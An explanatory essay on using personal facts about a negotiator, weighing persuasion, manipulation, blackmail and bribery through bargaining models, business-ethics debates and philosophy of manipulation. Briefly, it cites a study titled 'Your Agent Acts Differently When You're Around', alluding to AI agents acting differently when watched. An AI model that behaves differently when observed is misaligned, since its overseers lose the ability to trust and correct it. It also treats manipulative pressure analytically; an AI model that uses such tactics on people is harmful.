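# Using personal data about a negotiator to influence them: persuasion, manipulation and the ethics of targeted pressure

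## Ways to use a personal fact in a negotiation, and what each changes

Using personal data in a negotiation means collecting facts about the other negotiator, such as her family, health, money or legal history, and acting on them to change what she agrees to. The practice ranges from ordinary courtesy to blackmail. Economists have studied bargaining, or how two parties divide a gain that neither can get alone, while philosophers ask which ways of changing another person's decision are acceptable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), philosophers seldom studied ordinary manipulation in its own right until recently, and worries about online and other technological manipulation now drive much of the interest. The same questions apply to AI systems that persuade or bargain on someone's behalf.

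Suppose Dana is negotiating a supply contract on behalf of a hospital group. The group would pay at most $1,000,000, and supplying the goods would cost the vendor $600,000. These are the two sides' reservation prices, the worst prices each would accept rather than walk away. Any price in between leaves both better off than no deal, and they are bargaining over how to split the $400,000 difference.

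The vendor's side has also found out three things about Dana. A public court docket lists a custody hearing for her on Friday. She has mentioned on social media that her son is ill. A sealed record, which the vendor had no right to see, contains an old conviction. All three are personal facts because they concern Dana and have no bearing on the goods or the hospitals' budget. Dana is the negotiator, the person whose decision the other side wants to change. The vendor is the persuader, and the hospital group is Dana's principal, the organisation she acts for.

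The vendor could do at least seven things with what it knows.

| Use | What the vendor does | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Accommodating | Moves Friday's meeting to the following week because of the hearing | How much it costs Dana to go on talking |
| Inferring | Guesses from the docket that she wants to finish by Thursday, and holds out for more | The vendor's estimate of how long she can wait |
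| Giving a reason | Openly offers to close by Wednesday, because that would free her for the hearing | The terms on offer |
| Tailoring | Chooses a gentle, unhurried tone because her son is ill | How the offer sounds to her |
| Exploiting stress | Times its final offer for Thursday night | The state she is in when she decides |
| Threatening to reveal | Warns her that it will disclose the conviction unless she signs | What happens to her if she refuses |
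| Offering a private favour | Offers to pay for her custody lawyer if she signs | What she personally gets if she agrees |

The vendor could use the hearing in five of these ways, so knowing which fact the vendor holds does not tell us how the vendor is using it. The uses also differ in whether Dana can find out. If the vendor infers her deadline and holds out, she sees only a stubborn counterpart and may never learn about the docket search. The vendor takes a risk by openly offering an early closing, because the offer shows Dana that somebody has been reading about her custody case, and she may react badly.

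### Persuasion, deception, coercion and manipulation

Rational persuasion means changing someone's decision by giving reasons the persuader believes are true and relevant. The vendor who offers to close on Wednesday and explains why is doing this. Dana can weigh the offer, or answer that Friday makes no difference to her, and she is no worse off for hearing it.

Deception means tricking a person into a false belief. None of the seven uses requires it, but several can easily be combined with it. A vendor who knows about Friday might invent a rival customer who will take the stock on Thursday evening. The lie would be about the deal, but the vendor would have chosen it because of a fact about Dana.

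Coercion means getting someone to act by threatening to make them worse off if they refuse. The threat to reveal Dana's conviction is blackmail, a form of coercion in which someone demands something in return for not revealing damaging information.

Manipulation, the difficult case, has a working definition as influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion and that people usually think suspect. The philosopher Joseph Raz, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, said that manipulation, unlike coercion, leaves a person's options alone and instead "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". By this distinction, the threat to reveal changes Dana's options. The Thursday-night offer could contain exactly the terms she would have seen on Tuesday morning, but the vendor is counting on her to consider them less well.

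Philosophers do not agree on what counts as manipulation. Some define it as bypassing reason, others as trickery or pressure, and some doubt that there is a single definition to find. The encyclopedia's entry starts from ten everyday tactics, including guilt trips, nagging, charm and playing up something the other person already fears, and notes that readers may not count every one as manipulation.

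Tailoring shows why the dispute matters in practice. Charm is on the list of ten, yet the same entry describes it as odd to call dressing up for a job interview manipulation, even though the clothes tell the interviewer almost nothing about what the person is like on an ordinary day. A gentle tone with the mother of a sick child may be plain decency, or it may be a way of making $900,000 sound like a kindness. A listener might be unable to tell which, and the salesperson might not be sure either.

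Some of the uses hardly fit the vocabulary. When the vendor infers Dana's deadline, it changes its own conduct and doesn't try to change how she thinks. A vendor can accommodate her without aiming to influence her, although it may well hope for some gratitude. The private favour changes Dana's options, as the threat does, but it adds one, so she is where she was before if she turns down the offer to pay the lawyer's fees.

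### An even split

How far a personal fact can move the price is a separate matter from what to call the tactic, and bargaining theory has two standard ways of working it out. The older comes from the mathematician John Nash. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked how much two rational people should expect to get from an opportunity to bargain. He described no offers or counter-offers. He laid down conditions that a reasonable result ought to meet: no other available deal is better for both sides, two people in symmetrical positions come out equal, and striking out deals that the parties would not have chosen anyway does not change the one they do choose. He then proved that a single rule satisfies these conditions. The parties settle on the deal that maximises

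(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

where u is what each side gets from the deal and d is its disagreement payoff, which is what it has left if there is no deal. Each bracket is therefore one side's gain from agreeing.

In Dana's case both sides get nothing if the talks fail, so both disagreement payoffs are zero. At a price p the vendor gains p − 600,000 and the hospital group gains 1,000,000 − p. At $700,000 the gains are $100,000 and $300,000, and their product is 30 billion. At $900,000 the gains are reversed, so the product is the same. The product is largest at $800,000, halfway between the two sides' limits, where each side gains $200,000 and the product is 40 billion. Nash measured gains in utility, a numerical scale of how much each party wants something, so the product rule does not always split the money equally. But he showed that both sides get the same money profit when, for each side, a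 dollar more or less matters about equally across the whole range of prices.

A fact about Dana moves this price only if it changes something inside the brackets. Suppose the vendor openly offers an early closing and, for simplicity, that Dana is buying for herself. Closing by Wednesday is worth $20,000 to her and costs the vendor $5,000 in overtime. The total gain rises from $400,000 to $415,000, so each side gets $207,500 and the price rises to $812,500. Dana pays $12,500 more for an early closing worth $20,000 to her, so she is $7,500 better off. A higher price therefore doesn't by itself show that anyone has taken advantage of her.

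Nash's own example also depends on knowing the other person. Two people called Bill and Jack have a few small goods and no money. Bill trades a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. On the values Nash assigns, Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5. They can find that exchange only because each knows what the other likes. Nash assumes that each bargainer has "full knowledge of the tastes and preferences of the other". Much of what a negotiator learns about a counterpart is harmless in this way.

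### What it costs to be in a hurry

Nash's formula leaves out time, and the custody hearing matters mostly because of time pressure. The economist Ariel Rubinstein included time in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982), which models two players who must divide a pie of size 1. One proposes a division, and the other either accepts it or refuses and makes the next proposal. There is no limit on the number of rounds, but the players value a share of the pie less the later they get it. Each player has a discount factor, written δ, which is the present value of getting one unit of pie a round later. A player with a δ of 0.9 values a dollar in the next round at 90 cents now, and a lower δ means the player is in more of a hurry.

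Let δs be the seller's discount factor and δb the buyer's. Call the vendor's share x in rounds when the vendor proposes, and y in rounds when Dana does. Neither wants to offer more than it takes to get a yes. If Dana is proposing, the vendor could refuse and collect x a round later, which is worth δs·x today, so she offers exactly that and y = δs·x. If the vendor is proposing, Dana could refuse and collect 1 − y a round later, worth δb(1 − y) today, so the vendor leaves her exactly that and 1 − x = δb(1 − y). Substituting δs·x for y and solving gives the vendor's share when it moves first:

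x = (1 − δb) / (1 − δsδb)

Suppose that both sides are equally patient, with discount factors of 0.9. The vendor's share is 0.1 / 0.19, or about 52.6% of the $400,000, and the price is about $810,500. This is $10,500 more than Nash's figure because the vendor makes the first offer. Now suppose that the hearing makes the buyer's side more anxious to finish, so that δb falls to 0.8. The vendor's share becomes 0.2 / 0.28, or about 71.4%, and the price rises to about $885,700, although the goods are the same and the vendor has made no threat. Dana accepts at once, because the slightly better division she could get by refusing would come a round later and be worth no more to her.

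The gap is nearly as wide if Dana makes the first offer instead of the vendor, with prices of about $789,500 and $857,100. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) survey this family of models in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*. They give the general result that more patience always helps a bargainer, and they show that the advantage of going first disappears as the pause between offers shrinks towards zero. The price then settles at $800,000 with equal patience, the same as Nash's, and at about $871,700 with the unequal discount factors, so most of the penalty for impatience remains.

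The size of the penalty depends heavily on the form the cost of waiting takes. Rubinstein also solved a version in which every round costs each side a fixed sum, such as a day's fees. If the vendor moves first and its daily cost is even slightly lower than the buyer's, the vendor gets the entire surplus, which here means a price of $1,000,000. A real supply contract is unlikely to turn out that way, which is a reason to trust the direction of these results more than the dollar figures.

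With that caution, we can use the model to estimate roughly what the docket search is worth. A vendor who believed Dana was in no hurry would open at $810,500, and she would gladly accept. A vendor who knows about Friday opens at $885,700. The inference is therefore worth about $75,000 to the vendor, and the buyer's side loses the same amount. A vendor who accommodates Dana by moving the meeting removes her reason to hurry and gives up that $75,000 advantage, which may help explain why people count it as a courtesy.

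The figure of 0.8 in the calculation is open to challenge because it treats Dana's hurry as the buyer's. The hospital group has no custody hearing, and it could send a colleague on Friday if it knew it had a reason to. The higher price assumes that Dana keeps handling the negotiation and that her own wish to finish determines how she bargains.

### What a threat adds

Nash's 1950 paper excludes the threat to reveal, because it covers only situations in which neither person can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. Disclosing someone's conviction plainly affects their well-being without their consent. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to situations in which threats play a role. In the later model, as Binmore and colleagues describe it, each side first commits to what it will do if the talks fail. Those threats set the disagreement payoffs,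 and the parties then divide the gains above those payoffs.

Suppose again that Dana is buying for herself, and that exposure would cost her an amount D, measured in dollars. Her disagreement payoff falls from zero to −D, so her gain from agreeing is now 1,000,000 − p + D. The product to maximise becomes

(p − 600,000) × (1,000,000 − p + D)

and it peaks at p = 800,000 + D/2. If exposure would cost her $60,000, the price is $830,000. She pays $30,000 more than she would have paid and gets nothing for it except the vendor's silence, whereas the early closing at least bought her two days. Her reservation price has moved too, from $1,000,000 to $1,060,000, so a large enough threat can push her into paying more than the goods are worth to her. On these figures that happens once D passes $400,000.

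Carrying out the threat may also hurt the vendor, for example through a lawsuit or a prosecution over the sealed record. If that loss is C, the vendor's disagreement payoff also falls by C, and the price becomes 800,000 + (D − C)/2. If the vendor would lose as much as Dana, the threat doesn't raise the price, even if she believes it.

The tactic's weak point is that she may have little reason to believe the threat. Once the talks have failed, disclosing the conviction brings the vendor no contract and exposes it to that cost. Binmore and colleagues insist that Nash's threat theory is meaningful only if threats are conditional commitments. In their alternating-offers analysis, the other side can dismiss a threat made without such a commitment as bombast, unless the person who made it would want to carry it out.

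The economist Thomas Schelling wrote at length about how people get round this difficulty. Schelling (1980) points out that a party can make a threat believable by referring to its future dealings, since carrying out the threat gains nothing today but makes the next one credible. A vendor that bargains with hundreds of buyers can give this reason, while a one-off seller mostly can't. Schelling also observed that an extortionate threat often has no force until somebody can attach it to an ordinary, legitimate bargain, which in this case is the supply contract. A negotiator can therefore protect herself by being unable or unwilling to discuss anything outside the agenda. Publicity can also help her if making the threat in public would harm the party behind it. It would harm the vendor, because witnesses would learn that it had got hold of a sealed record.

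The D/2 figure also depends on how the talks would end. Binmore and colleagues distinguish between a party choosing to leave, an outside event breaking off the negotiation, and an endless deadlock. In their model, an option to leave affects the price only if it is better than what the party can get by staying. A rival supplier's offer of $950,000 would not help the hospital group, because the group can already expect a lower price from the vendor. A rival offer of $750,000 would bring the vendor down to $750,000.

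The same reasoning applies to exposure. If the vendor will disclose the conviction only if Dana walks out, the threat worsens an option she was not going to use, and in this model the price does not change. The D/2 result applies when any refusal might make the talks collapse and a collapse leads to disclosure. A blackmailer who wants the money therefore has an interest in making the target feel that any refusal carries this risk.

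A threat may extract much more than half of D from Dana, because she is spending the hospital group's money while the loss from disclosure would fall on her. The analysis above assumes that the same person pays the price and fears exposure.

### Which uses the models leave out

Both models assume two rational people who already know each other's preferences, so they leave out the process of inferring them. In practice neither side knows the other's reservation price, and Schelling describes an opening stage in which each tries to discover the other's and misrepresent its own. Personal facts are attractive at that stage because Dana cannot easily bluff about them. Even if she claims to be in no hurry, her hearing is still on the docket. The $75,000 figure comes from comparing a vendor who knows about her hurry with one who is wrong about it. A real vendor would be somewhere in between, watching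 her replies for hints.

Neither model accounts for exploiting stress, at least if stress means that Dana thinks less clearly, because players in both models judge an offer as well the night before a custody hearing as at any other time. Binmore and colleagues acknowledge this openly. Earlier economists had attributed the outcome of a bargain to a vague "bargaining ability", and even von Neumann and Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, thought that unmodelled psychology would decide it. Nash instead fixed the players' preferences and treated the rest of their psychology as irrelevant.

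The theory can handle the deadline that comes with a Thursday-night offer. If Dana truly has no chance to reply before Friday, the vendor has stopped taking turns with her and made a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Binmore and colleagues accept that such offers are overwhelmingly important wherever people can really commit to them. If the vendor would happily resume on Monday, the "final" offer is a bluff that a rested negotiator would call. The vendor may be hoping that a tired one won't, and the models don't cover the effect of tiredness.

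Tailoring also drops out, because an offer at a given price has the same value to a rational player whatever the tone of the email. Accommodating counts only as a change in Dana's patience, without the goodwill that might make her easier to deal with next year. Giving a reason still counts when it adds something of value to the deal, as the early closing did, but the literature on tactics mostly deals with other things. Schelling (1956) says at the outset of *An Essay on Bargaining* that he is not concerned with the part of bargaining that explores mutually profitable adjustments.

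Neither model can account for the private favour, because neither includes a principal, the party Dana is buying for. If Dana were buying for herself, an offer to pay her lawyer $20,000 would just be a $20,000 discount, and she would compare it with other discounts. The offer differs from a discount only because somebody else is paying for the supplies.

Real bargainers also depart from the models in a way that could help Dana. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* tested a version with unequal discount factors on human players. Rationality, learning and fairness all influenced the results, and the experimenters had to allow for a bias towards refusing inequitable offers to explain the size of the departures. A buyer who thinks $885,700 is an insult may turn it down even when accepting would serve her better, and a vendor who expects that will ask for less. How much less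 would depend on whether she can see what the vendor is doing. Dana can resent a high price, but she has no particular reason to connect it with a court docket.

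## The view that hard bargaining permits it

The most permissive view of Dana's case is that a negotiation has its own rules, and anyone who takes part accepts them. Albert Carr argued this in *Is Business Bluffing Ethical?*, a 1968 Harvard Business Review article. Theology of Work, a Christian project on workplace ethics, calls the article perhaps the classic defence of bluffing in business.

### Business as poker

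Carr compared business with poker. A player who bets heavily on a weak hand misleads everyone at the table, and nobody calls him a liar, because they all came prepared to do the same. In passages collected in Lee's *Albert Carr on Business Ethics*, Carr says it is proper in poker to bluff even a friend, and that the game depends on "concealment of one's strength and intentions". He thought the same of business because it has "the impersonal character of a game".

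The outline *Albert Carr “Is Business Bluffing Ethical?”* separates Carr's factual claims from his moral ones. The factual claims are that typical business practices break ordinary moral rules such as telling the whole truth, that many or most business people accept those practices, and that anyone who refuses to join in is at a serious disadvantage. His moral claim is that the practices are legitimate and that business people ought to follow them, not merely that they may. On this view, a vendor who went easy on Dana out of kindness would be negotiating badly.

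Carr wrote about bluffing, so a defender of the vendor has to add that studying the opponent is also part of the game. Poker supports this, because players watch each other for signs of nerves, remember how each of them played last month, and don't need permission to notice that an opponent is tired and wants to go home. A vendor that reads a public docket and then holds out for a higher price is doing something similar.

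### The duty to prepare

The vendor's representative is also bargaining with her employer's money. On the earlier figures, knowing about Friday's hearing was worth about $75,000. If she gave that up by not doing an hour's reading, her employer could fairly ask why. Textbooks list preparation as the first step of a negotiation and attribute many poor agreements to negotiators' lack of relevant knowledge.

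Rubinstein's model, in which patience affects the price, strengthens this argument. Few people would object if the vendor learned that the hospital group's financial year ends on Friday. A defender can ask how Dana's hearing differs, since both facts show how long the other side can wait.

Curiosity about a counterpart is useful in friendly bargaining too. *Toward a Better Understanding of the Mindsets of Negotiators* describes an "integrative mindset" that combines collaboration, curiosity and creativity. A vendor that knew nothing about Dana's week could not have offered her the early closing that left both of them better off, so a ban on learning anything personal would have a drawback for her too.

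But an employee's duty to prepare can't permit her to do what her employer has no right to do itself. The vendor had no right to see the sealed record, so its representative had none either. The argument supports thorough research by lawful means, but it offers less guidance on how the vendor may use the results.

### Cohen's defence of everyday manipulation

In *The Concept and Ethics of Manipulation*, the philosopher Shlomo Cohen (2025) defends manipulation well beyond business. He accepts that it is often morally bad but denies that it is inherently so. He holds that it is "not even typically bad" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), and that it seems bad only because people think of the most extreme examples. Many of his own examples are minor. A host who uses a little flattery to put an insecure guest at ease is manipulating her in Cohen's sense, and the evening goes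 better as a result.

In *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation* (2026), Cohen argues that manipulation as such is not "pro tanto" wrong, meaning wrong to some degree even when something else outweighs it. His first reason is that no wrong-making feature, such as deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case of manipulation. His second is that manipulation is a "social lubricant" that helps people cooperate and understand each other where giving reasons would fail or backfire. He thinks it implausible that something so useful is bad in itself.

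In the chapter *On Manipulation in Politics*, Cohen includes negotiation among the parts of political life where some kinds of manipulation are not bad or wrong at all.

These examples fit the gentle tone that the vendor might choose because Dana's son is ill. If she arrives upset and can't take in a complicated delivery schedule, the vendor's calm manner may help her reason clearly enough to judge the schedule on its merits.

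They fit the Thursday-night offer badly, because the vendor hopes that Dana will reason less well, and the only friction the offer removes is her resistance to a high price. Cohen's theory can explain the difference. He treats manipulation as a matter of degree, and an influence is a clearer case if, among other things, it exploits someone's psychological vulnerabilities, lacks transparency, or departs from what people would expect in the situation. The Thursday-night offer exploits a vulnerability and works best if Dana doesn't know why the vendor chose that time.

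On Cohen's view, calling the offer manipulation doesn't make it wrong, but his argument doesn't excuse it either. Even if some manipulation involves no exploitation, a critic can still object to this offer because it is exploitative. Robert Noggle, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, similarly points out that if we define manipulation in morally neutral terms, we still have to explain why the wrongful cases are wrong.

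### What negotiators say they accept

Surveys can test Carr's claim that business people accept these practices. Roy Lewicki of Ohio State University and Robert Robinson of Harvard Business School asked 320 MBA students at Ohio State and 736 at Harvard to rate how appropriate 18 tactics were, from 1 (least) to 7 (most). According to Ohio State University's *MBA Students Have Clear Ideas Of What Is Ethical In Negotiations* (1998), the students gave 5.84 to opening with a demand far above what one hopes to get, and 1.99 to intentionally misrepresenting facts to support one's position. They also generally accepted bluffing about the deal one would take and stalling to get a better one, but they rejected outright lies and bribery.

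Working out Dana's deadline and holding out, as the vendor does, most resembles stalling, although stalling does not generally involve a custody hearing. The rejection of bribery counts against the offer to pay her lawyer.

Robinson, Lewicki and Donahue (2000), in *Extending and testing a five factor model*, had MBA students on a semester-long negotiation course rate 30 deceptive tactics on a seven-point scale. They then used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds which items people tend to rate alike. The tactics fell into five groups:

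- traditional competitive bargaining
- attacking an opponent's network
- misrepresentation or lying
- misuse of information
- false promises

They used these results to build a 16-item questionnaire, the Self-reported Inappropriate Negotiation Strategies Scale, or SINS. One category, attacking an opponent's network, covers attempts to influence the people around a negotiator, such as her management. Telling the hospital group's managers about Dana's conviction would seem to belong there. Opening a sealed record seems to fall under another category, the misuse of information, which covers improper ways of gathering it.

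The grouping makes it hard to extend Carr's argument from bluffing to the other tactics. If the students had seen all 30 tactics as part of a single game, those who tolerated bluffing would have tended to tolerate the rest, and five separate groups would have been unlikely. We therefore can't infer that negotiators who accept bluffing also accept attacks on a person's network. Later researchers have also relied on the survey to distinguish acceptable tactics from unacceptable ones. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026), a study of AI agents in negotiation games, cites it as evidence that people consider deliberate misrepresentation and false promises inappropriate.

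The ratings are a poor guide to how negotiators would see the use of a child's illness, because Robinson and colleagues asked about deceptive tactics. A vendor need not deceive anyone to time an offer for a night when the child is doing badly.

The students in the 1998 results also disagreed with each other. Those at Harvard accepted most tactics more readily than those at Ohio State, and Americans accepted them more readily than students from other countries. Women, older people and those with more work experience were less accepting. The findings on age and experience are a problem for Carr's view, because if people learned to accept the game by playing it, those who have played longest should accept it most. But older people may differ from younger ones for other reasons.

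Robinson and colleagues also found that willingness to endorse the less ethical tactics was not directly related to how well people negotiated. This is some evidence against Carr's claim that refusing to use such practices puts a person at a serious disadvantage, but it is limited because a student on a course doesn't face the pressures of a firm that might lose its largest customer.

### What Dana has agreed to

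Theology of Work attributes the appeal of Carr's argument to the assumption that everyone knows bluffing may occur. Dana surely knows that the vendor may exaggerate its lowest price, but it doesn't follow that she has agreed to let the vendor use her son's illness. Carr excused bluffing on the grounds that business is impersonal, and a tactic designed for the mother of a sick child is very personal. A poker player may study an opponent's face, but having a friend phone the opponent with bad news from home during a hand is not part of the game.

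A defender might reply that experienced negotiators expect their counterparts to look them up, and that Dana could have prepared for it. But expecting to be looked up does not amount to agreeing to it, just as a traveller who holds on to her bag because she expects pickpockets has not consented to theft.

Dana chose a job that involves bargaining, but a tenant behind on the rent or a patient disputing a hospital bill has to negotiate whether or not they like the rules. Even for Dana, Carr's claim that nobody can survive in business without these practices weakens his argument that people consent to them, because those who accept them may have had little choice. Someone who dislikes bluffing can give up poker without losing her income. Dana's son, whose illness the vendor would be using, has not agreed to any of these practices.

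Carr's critics can also say that an accepted practice may still be wrong. Tenbrunsel and Bazerman (2020) argue that negotiators often act against their own values without realising it, which they call bounded ethicality. They attribute this largely to "ethical fading", in which people stop seeing that a decision has an ethical side. If they are right, a tactic could be common among negotiators who would be ashamed of it on reflection.

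Carr's best answer is that his argument rests on consent as well as popularity. A punch that would be an assault in the street is fair in a boxing ring because both boxers agreed to the fight. Philosophers who think manipulation is presumptively wrong make similar exceptions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Marcia Baron defends a view of this kind, on which trickery in games and athletic contests may not be wrong at all. But boxers agree only to particular kinds of punches, so we still have to work out what Dana agreed to.

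Another philosopher, Patricia Greenspan, approaches this without an analogy to games. In the encyclopedia's summary, she suggests that manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of the relationship between the two people, and that these terms vary. A vendor owes a buyer less candour than a doctor owes a patient. This gives the permissive view more limited support than the poker analogy does. It would excuse a vendor for withholding its lowest price, but it would excuse using the son's illness only if business counterparts generally understood that they could use each other's families to apply pressure, and the surveys contain no evidence of such an understanding.

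### Agreeing the rules, and looking each other up

If consent is the difficulty, the parties can try to settle it beforehand. In the Ohio State University account, Lewicki himself advised negotiators to discuss ground rules and state their expectations, particularly with people they don't know well. There is some evidence that clear standards change behaviour. In Aquino's (1998) *The Effects of Ethical Climate and the Availability of Alternatives*, 80 MBA students played a car manufacturer and a components supplier. They deceived each other less and reached more equal agreements when ethical standards were salient.

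A rule against using personal facts is harder to propose than a rule against lying. If Dana opens by asking the vendor not to use facts about her family, she tells the vendor there is something to find. The hospital group could avoid this by putting the same clause in all its supply negotiations, whoever handles them, so that the request reveals nothing about Dana.

The other reply is that lawfully available facts are open to both sides. The vendor can read the docket, and Dana can look up the vendor's representative. This partly answers the complaint that the vendor has an unfair advantage, at least when both sides have the time and money to search. But one side may still be more exposed than the other. If the representative has had an uneventful year, Dana's search will turn up nothing she can use. Defenders of hard bargaining may not see this as an objection, since people come to every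 negotiation with different needs and different amounts of time, just as poker players are dealt different hands.

There is also a practical reason to doubt that such freedom benefits both sides. *Truth or consequences* examined what people did in negotiations, whereas most earlier research had used questionnaires about attitudes or intentions. When one side used a few competitive or unethical tactics, the other answered with as many or more, though a large number drew a smaller response. Two negotiators who search each other's personal data for an advantage may therefore both end up worse off than if neither had looked.

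### Where its holders agree and divide

The permissive view clearly allows the vendor to move the meeting, openly offer an early closing and speak gently to Dana. It also allows the vendor to infer her deadline from the docket and hold out, because the docket is public and the vendor tells no lie. Students who accept stalling would probably accept this too.

This view gives little support to the private favour. Poker players who secretly pay one another off at the other players' expense break the rules by colluding, and here the hospital group would lose out. The threat to reveal the conviction is no easier to defend, because it relies on the sealed record. If the conviction had been public, holders of the view could disagree about the threat, since some people think one may threaten to do anything one may lawfully do.

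They are most likely to disagree about the Thursday-night offer. Someone who takes the poker comparison at face value will say that wearing an opponent down is an old and legitimate way to win. Someone who cares more about what the players agreed to could accept a late session that tires both sides equally, but still object to one that the vendor scheduled because of what Dana would be facing in the morning.

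## The view that the wrong lies in manipulating the negotiator's judgement

A critic of the Thursday-night offer can argue that, whatever Dana agreed to and whatever the customs of the trade, it is wrong for the vendor to want her to decide worse than she would on a normal day. To support this, the critic needs a definition of manipulation that covers the offer but not ordinary salesmanship, and an explanation of why manipulation is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats these as separate questions, and notes that few philosophers define manipulation simply as wrongful influence. Under that definition, the critic would have to show that the vendor acted wrongly before she could call the offer manipulation, so calling it that would not support her case.

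### Hidden influence

*Technology, Autonomy, and Manipulation* (2019), by Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, defines manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that the person affected isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Framing is one example. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90% of patients survive it than if they hear that 10% die. A surgeon who picks the first wording for that reason influences the patient without her noticing, although every word is true.

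Tailoring looks manipulative on this definition, even if the vendor means well. Dana can hear that the vendor's representative is speaking gently, but she doesn't know that the representative chose the tone after reading about her son. The Thursday-night offer is less clear, because Dana knows about the offer, the deadline and her own hearing, and she might easily guess the rest. If the vendor told her that it had chosen the hour because she would be tired, it would no longer be hiding anything. But she would be just as tired, so it seems odd that the admission should clear the vendor.

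Guilt trips and nagging raise the same difficulty, since people call them manipulative even though they are hard to miss. Some philosophers reply that the manipulator hides the intention rather than the influence, but a teenager who nags for a new phone makes the intention plain. Werner (2024) reports in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* that Susser and his co-authors instead classify open influence as either persuasion, perhaps by bad reasons, or coercion. This saves the definition, but it is hard to say whether a week of nagging is persuasion or coercion.

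### Trickery

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) describes a manipulator as someone who adjusts another person's "psychological levers". The levers are belief, desire and emotion, and each has ideal settings. Beliefs should be true, and a person making a decision should attend to the relevant ones. Her desires should follow her judgement about what she has most reason to do. Her emotions should suit the facts and draw her attention to things in proportion to their importance. Manipulating someone means trying to move her levers away from these settings.

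One of his examples is close to Dana's situation. Jill is worried that her employer is about to lay people off. While she and her partner Jack are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays, Jack brings up the lay-offs to make her anxious so that he can bully her into visiting his. Jack doesn't lie, but this is manipulation because he wants the lay-offs to dominate her thinking about a decision they have nothing to do with.

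A vendor that brought up the son's illness during an argument about delivery penalties would be doing what Jack did. The Thursday-night offer is harder to classify because Dana is already anxious. Noggle specifies in a note that a manipulator tries to move someone further from the ideal than she already is, and a vendor that merely times its offer for when Dana is anxious may not have moved her. It has moved her if the deadline is a bluff, because she then has a false belief about what will happen on Monday, or if it uses the late hour to make signing feel more urgent than it is.

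Whether tailoring is manipulation depends on what the vendor's representative believes. Noggle measures the ideal settings by the persuader's own view of them, just as someone who sincerely says something false is mistaken, not lying. If the representative writes gently because she thinks one should write that way to a worried mother, she isn't manipulating Dana. But the same email would be manipulative if she wrote it to make $900,000 feel like a kindness, knowing that it isn't one. Noggle accepts that outsiders will seldom be able to tell the difference, and he concludes that we should discourage manipulation by getting people to examine their own intentions, more than by blaming or punishing them.

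Because this definition relies on the persuader's own view, it excludes some troubling cases. Noggle accepts that a sincere racist who stirs up racial fears is not manipulating anyone, though he may be doing something worse. Werner gives a more extreme example in Egon, who values only his own desires and is convinced that other people are in their ideal state when they serve him. Egon can frighten and deceive people as much as he likes without counting as a manipulator. A more ordinary case is a salesperson who has convinced herself that her price is a bargain. She can play on a buyer's fears with a clear conscience, and by Noggle's definition she isn't manipulating the buyer. Other philosophers, including Jason Hanna, ask instead whether the belief or feeling really is faulty, so on their view people can manipulate each other without knowing it.

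Claudia Mills (1995), in *Politics and Manipulation*, defines manipulation more narrowly, as knowingly offering bad reasons disguised as good ones. A bluffed deadline fits this definition exactly, but a gentle tone doesn't fit it well, because a tone is not a reason. Noggle objects to Mills's account on these grounds, saying that some manipulators offer no reasons at all.

Anne Barnhill (2014) keeps Noggle's ideals but adds the condition that falling short of them is typically, or in the circumstances probably, against the person's own interest. If Dana overpays, the hospital group loses the money, while she gets some sleep and a clear morning. Oddly, whether the vendor manipulated her would then depend on whether her self-interest includes doing her job well.

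Charm, peer pressure and nagging are the hardest cases for all these versions of the view, because they can work without tricking anyone. A buyer who gives in at the tenth phone call may have no false beliefs or misplaced feelings.

### When the fact is true and relevant

Suppose the vendor says on Wednesday that unless they settle that night, they will still be negotiating on Friday, when Dana has to be in court. The remark is true and relevant to how soon she should want to finish, and any worry she feels about missing the hearing is appropriate. The vendor passes Mills's test because it has given her a good reason and presented it as one, and it passes Noggle's because it has not moved her beliefs, desires or emotions away from the ideal. Many people would still find the remark unpleasant, and Dana might take it as a warning.

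If the vendor mentioned the custody hearing in every email until Dana could think of little else, it would be making one fact count for more than it should. Noggle gives a similar example in which Hansel and Gretel have agreed to take turns choosing where to have dinner. It is Gretel's turn, but Hansel sulks so that she will give his preference more weight than their agreement does. Dana and the vendor have no such agreement, so to say that the vendor had made too much of the hearing, we would need to know how much weight a custody case deserves in a decision about medical supplies. Noggle doubts that there are objective standards for which emotion is appropriate or which information is relevant.

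The vendor may also have made the fact relevant by reading the docket and then scheduling the last session for Friday. Its reminder would then be true only because of that scheduling. Philosophers distinguish manipulating a person from manipulating her situation, and an example from Joel Rudinow (1978), retold in the encyclopedia, shows the difference. A man convinces a police officer that he is about to kill himself, and the officer takes him to a psychiatric ward. The psychiatrist sees through the act, but hospital rules force her to admit him. The man seems to have manipulated them both, though only the officer has a false belief.

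Noggle prefers to call what happens to the psychiatrist "maneuvering". He compares maneuvering to herding cattle and manipulation to riding a horse. In his terms, a vendor that arranges a Friday session has maneuvered Dana without manipulating her.

Defenders of the trickery accounts are lenient towards true and relevant facts because they want to leave room for honest appeals to emotion. Noggle gives the example of a person who describes starving children in vivid detail so that the listener will give their suffering the weight it deserves. He calls this non-rational counselling and does not consider it manipulative. In Dana's negotiation, the vendor might describe what happens on a ward that runs out of supplies. Fear is a reasonable response if a shortage is likely, but a definition that counted every appeal to fear as manipulation would put this warning in the same category as Jack's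 remark about the lay-offs.

### Interfering with how she responds to reasons

In *Why Manipulation Is Wrong*, Massimo Renzo (2025) says that a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond properly to her reasons, so that she either fails to do what she has reason to do or does it for the wrong reason. He doesn't look for a faulty belief or feeling. He also denies that manipulators bypass a person's reasoning, because they need her to reason and want to use the result.

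This describes the Thursday-night offer well. The vendor needs Dana to weigh the price against the drawbacks of carrying on, and it has picked a time when she will do so badly. Even if the price is fair, the gentle tone also counts as manipulation if the vendor hopes she will accept out of gratitude rather than because of the terms.

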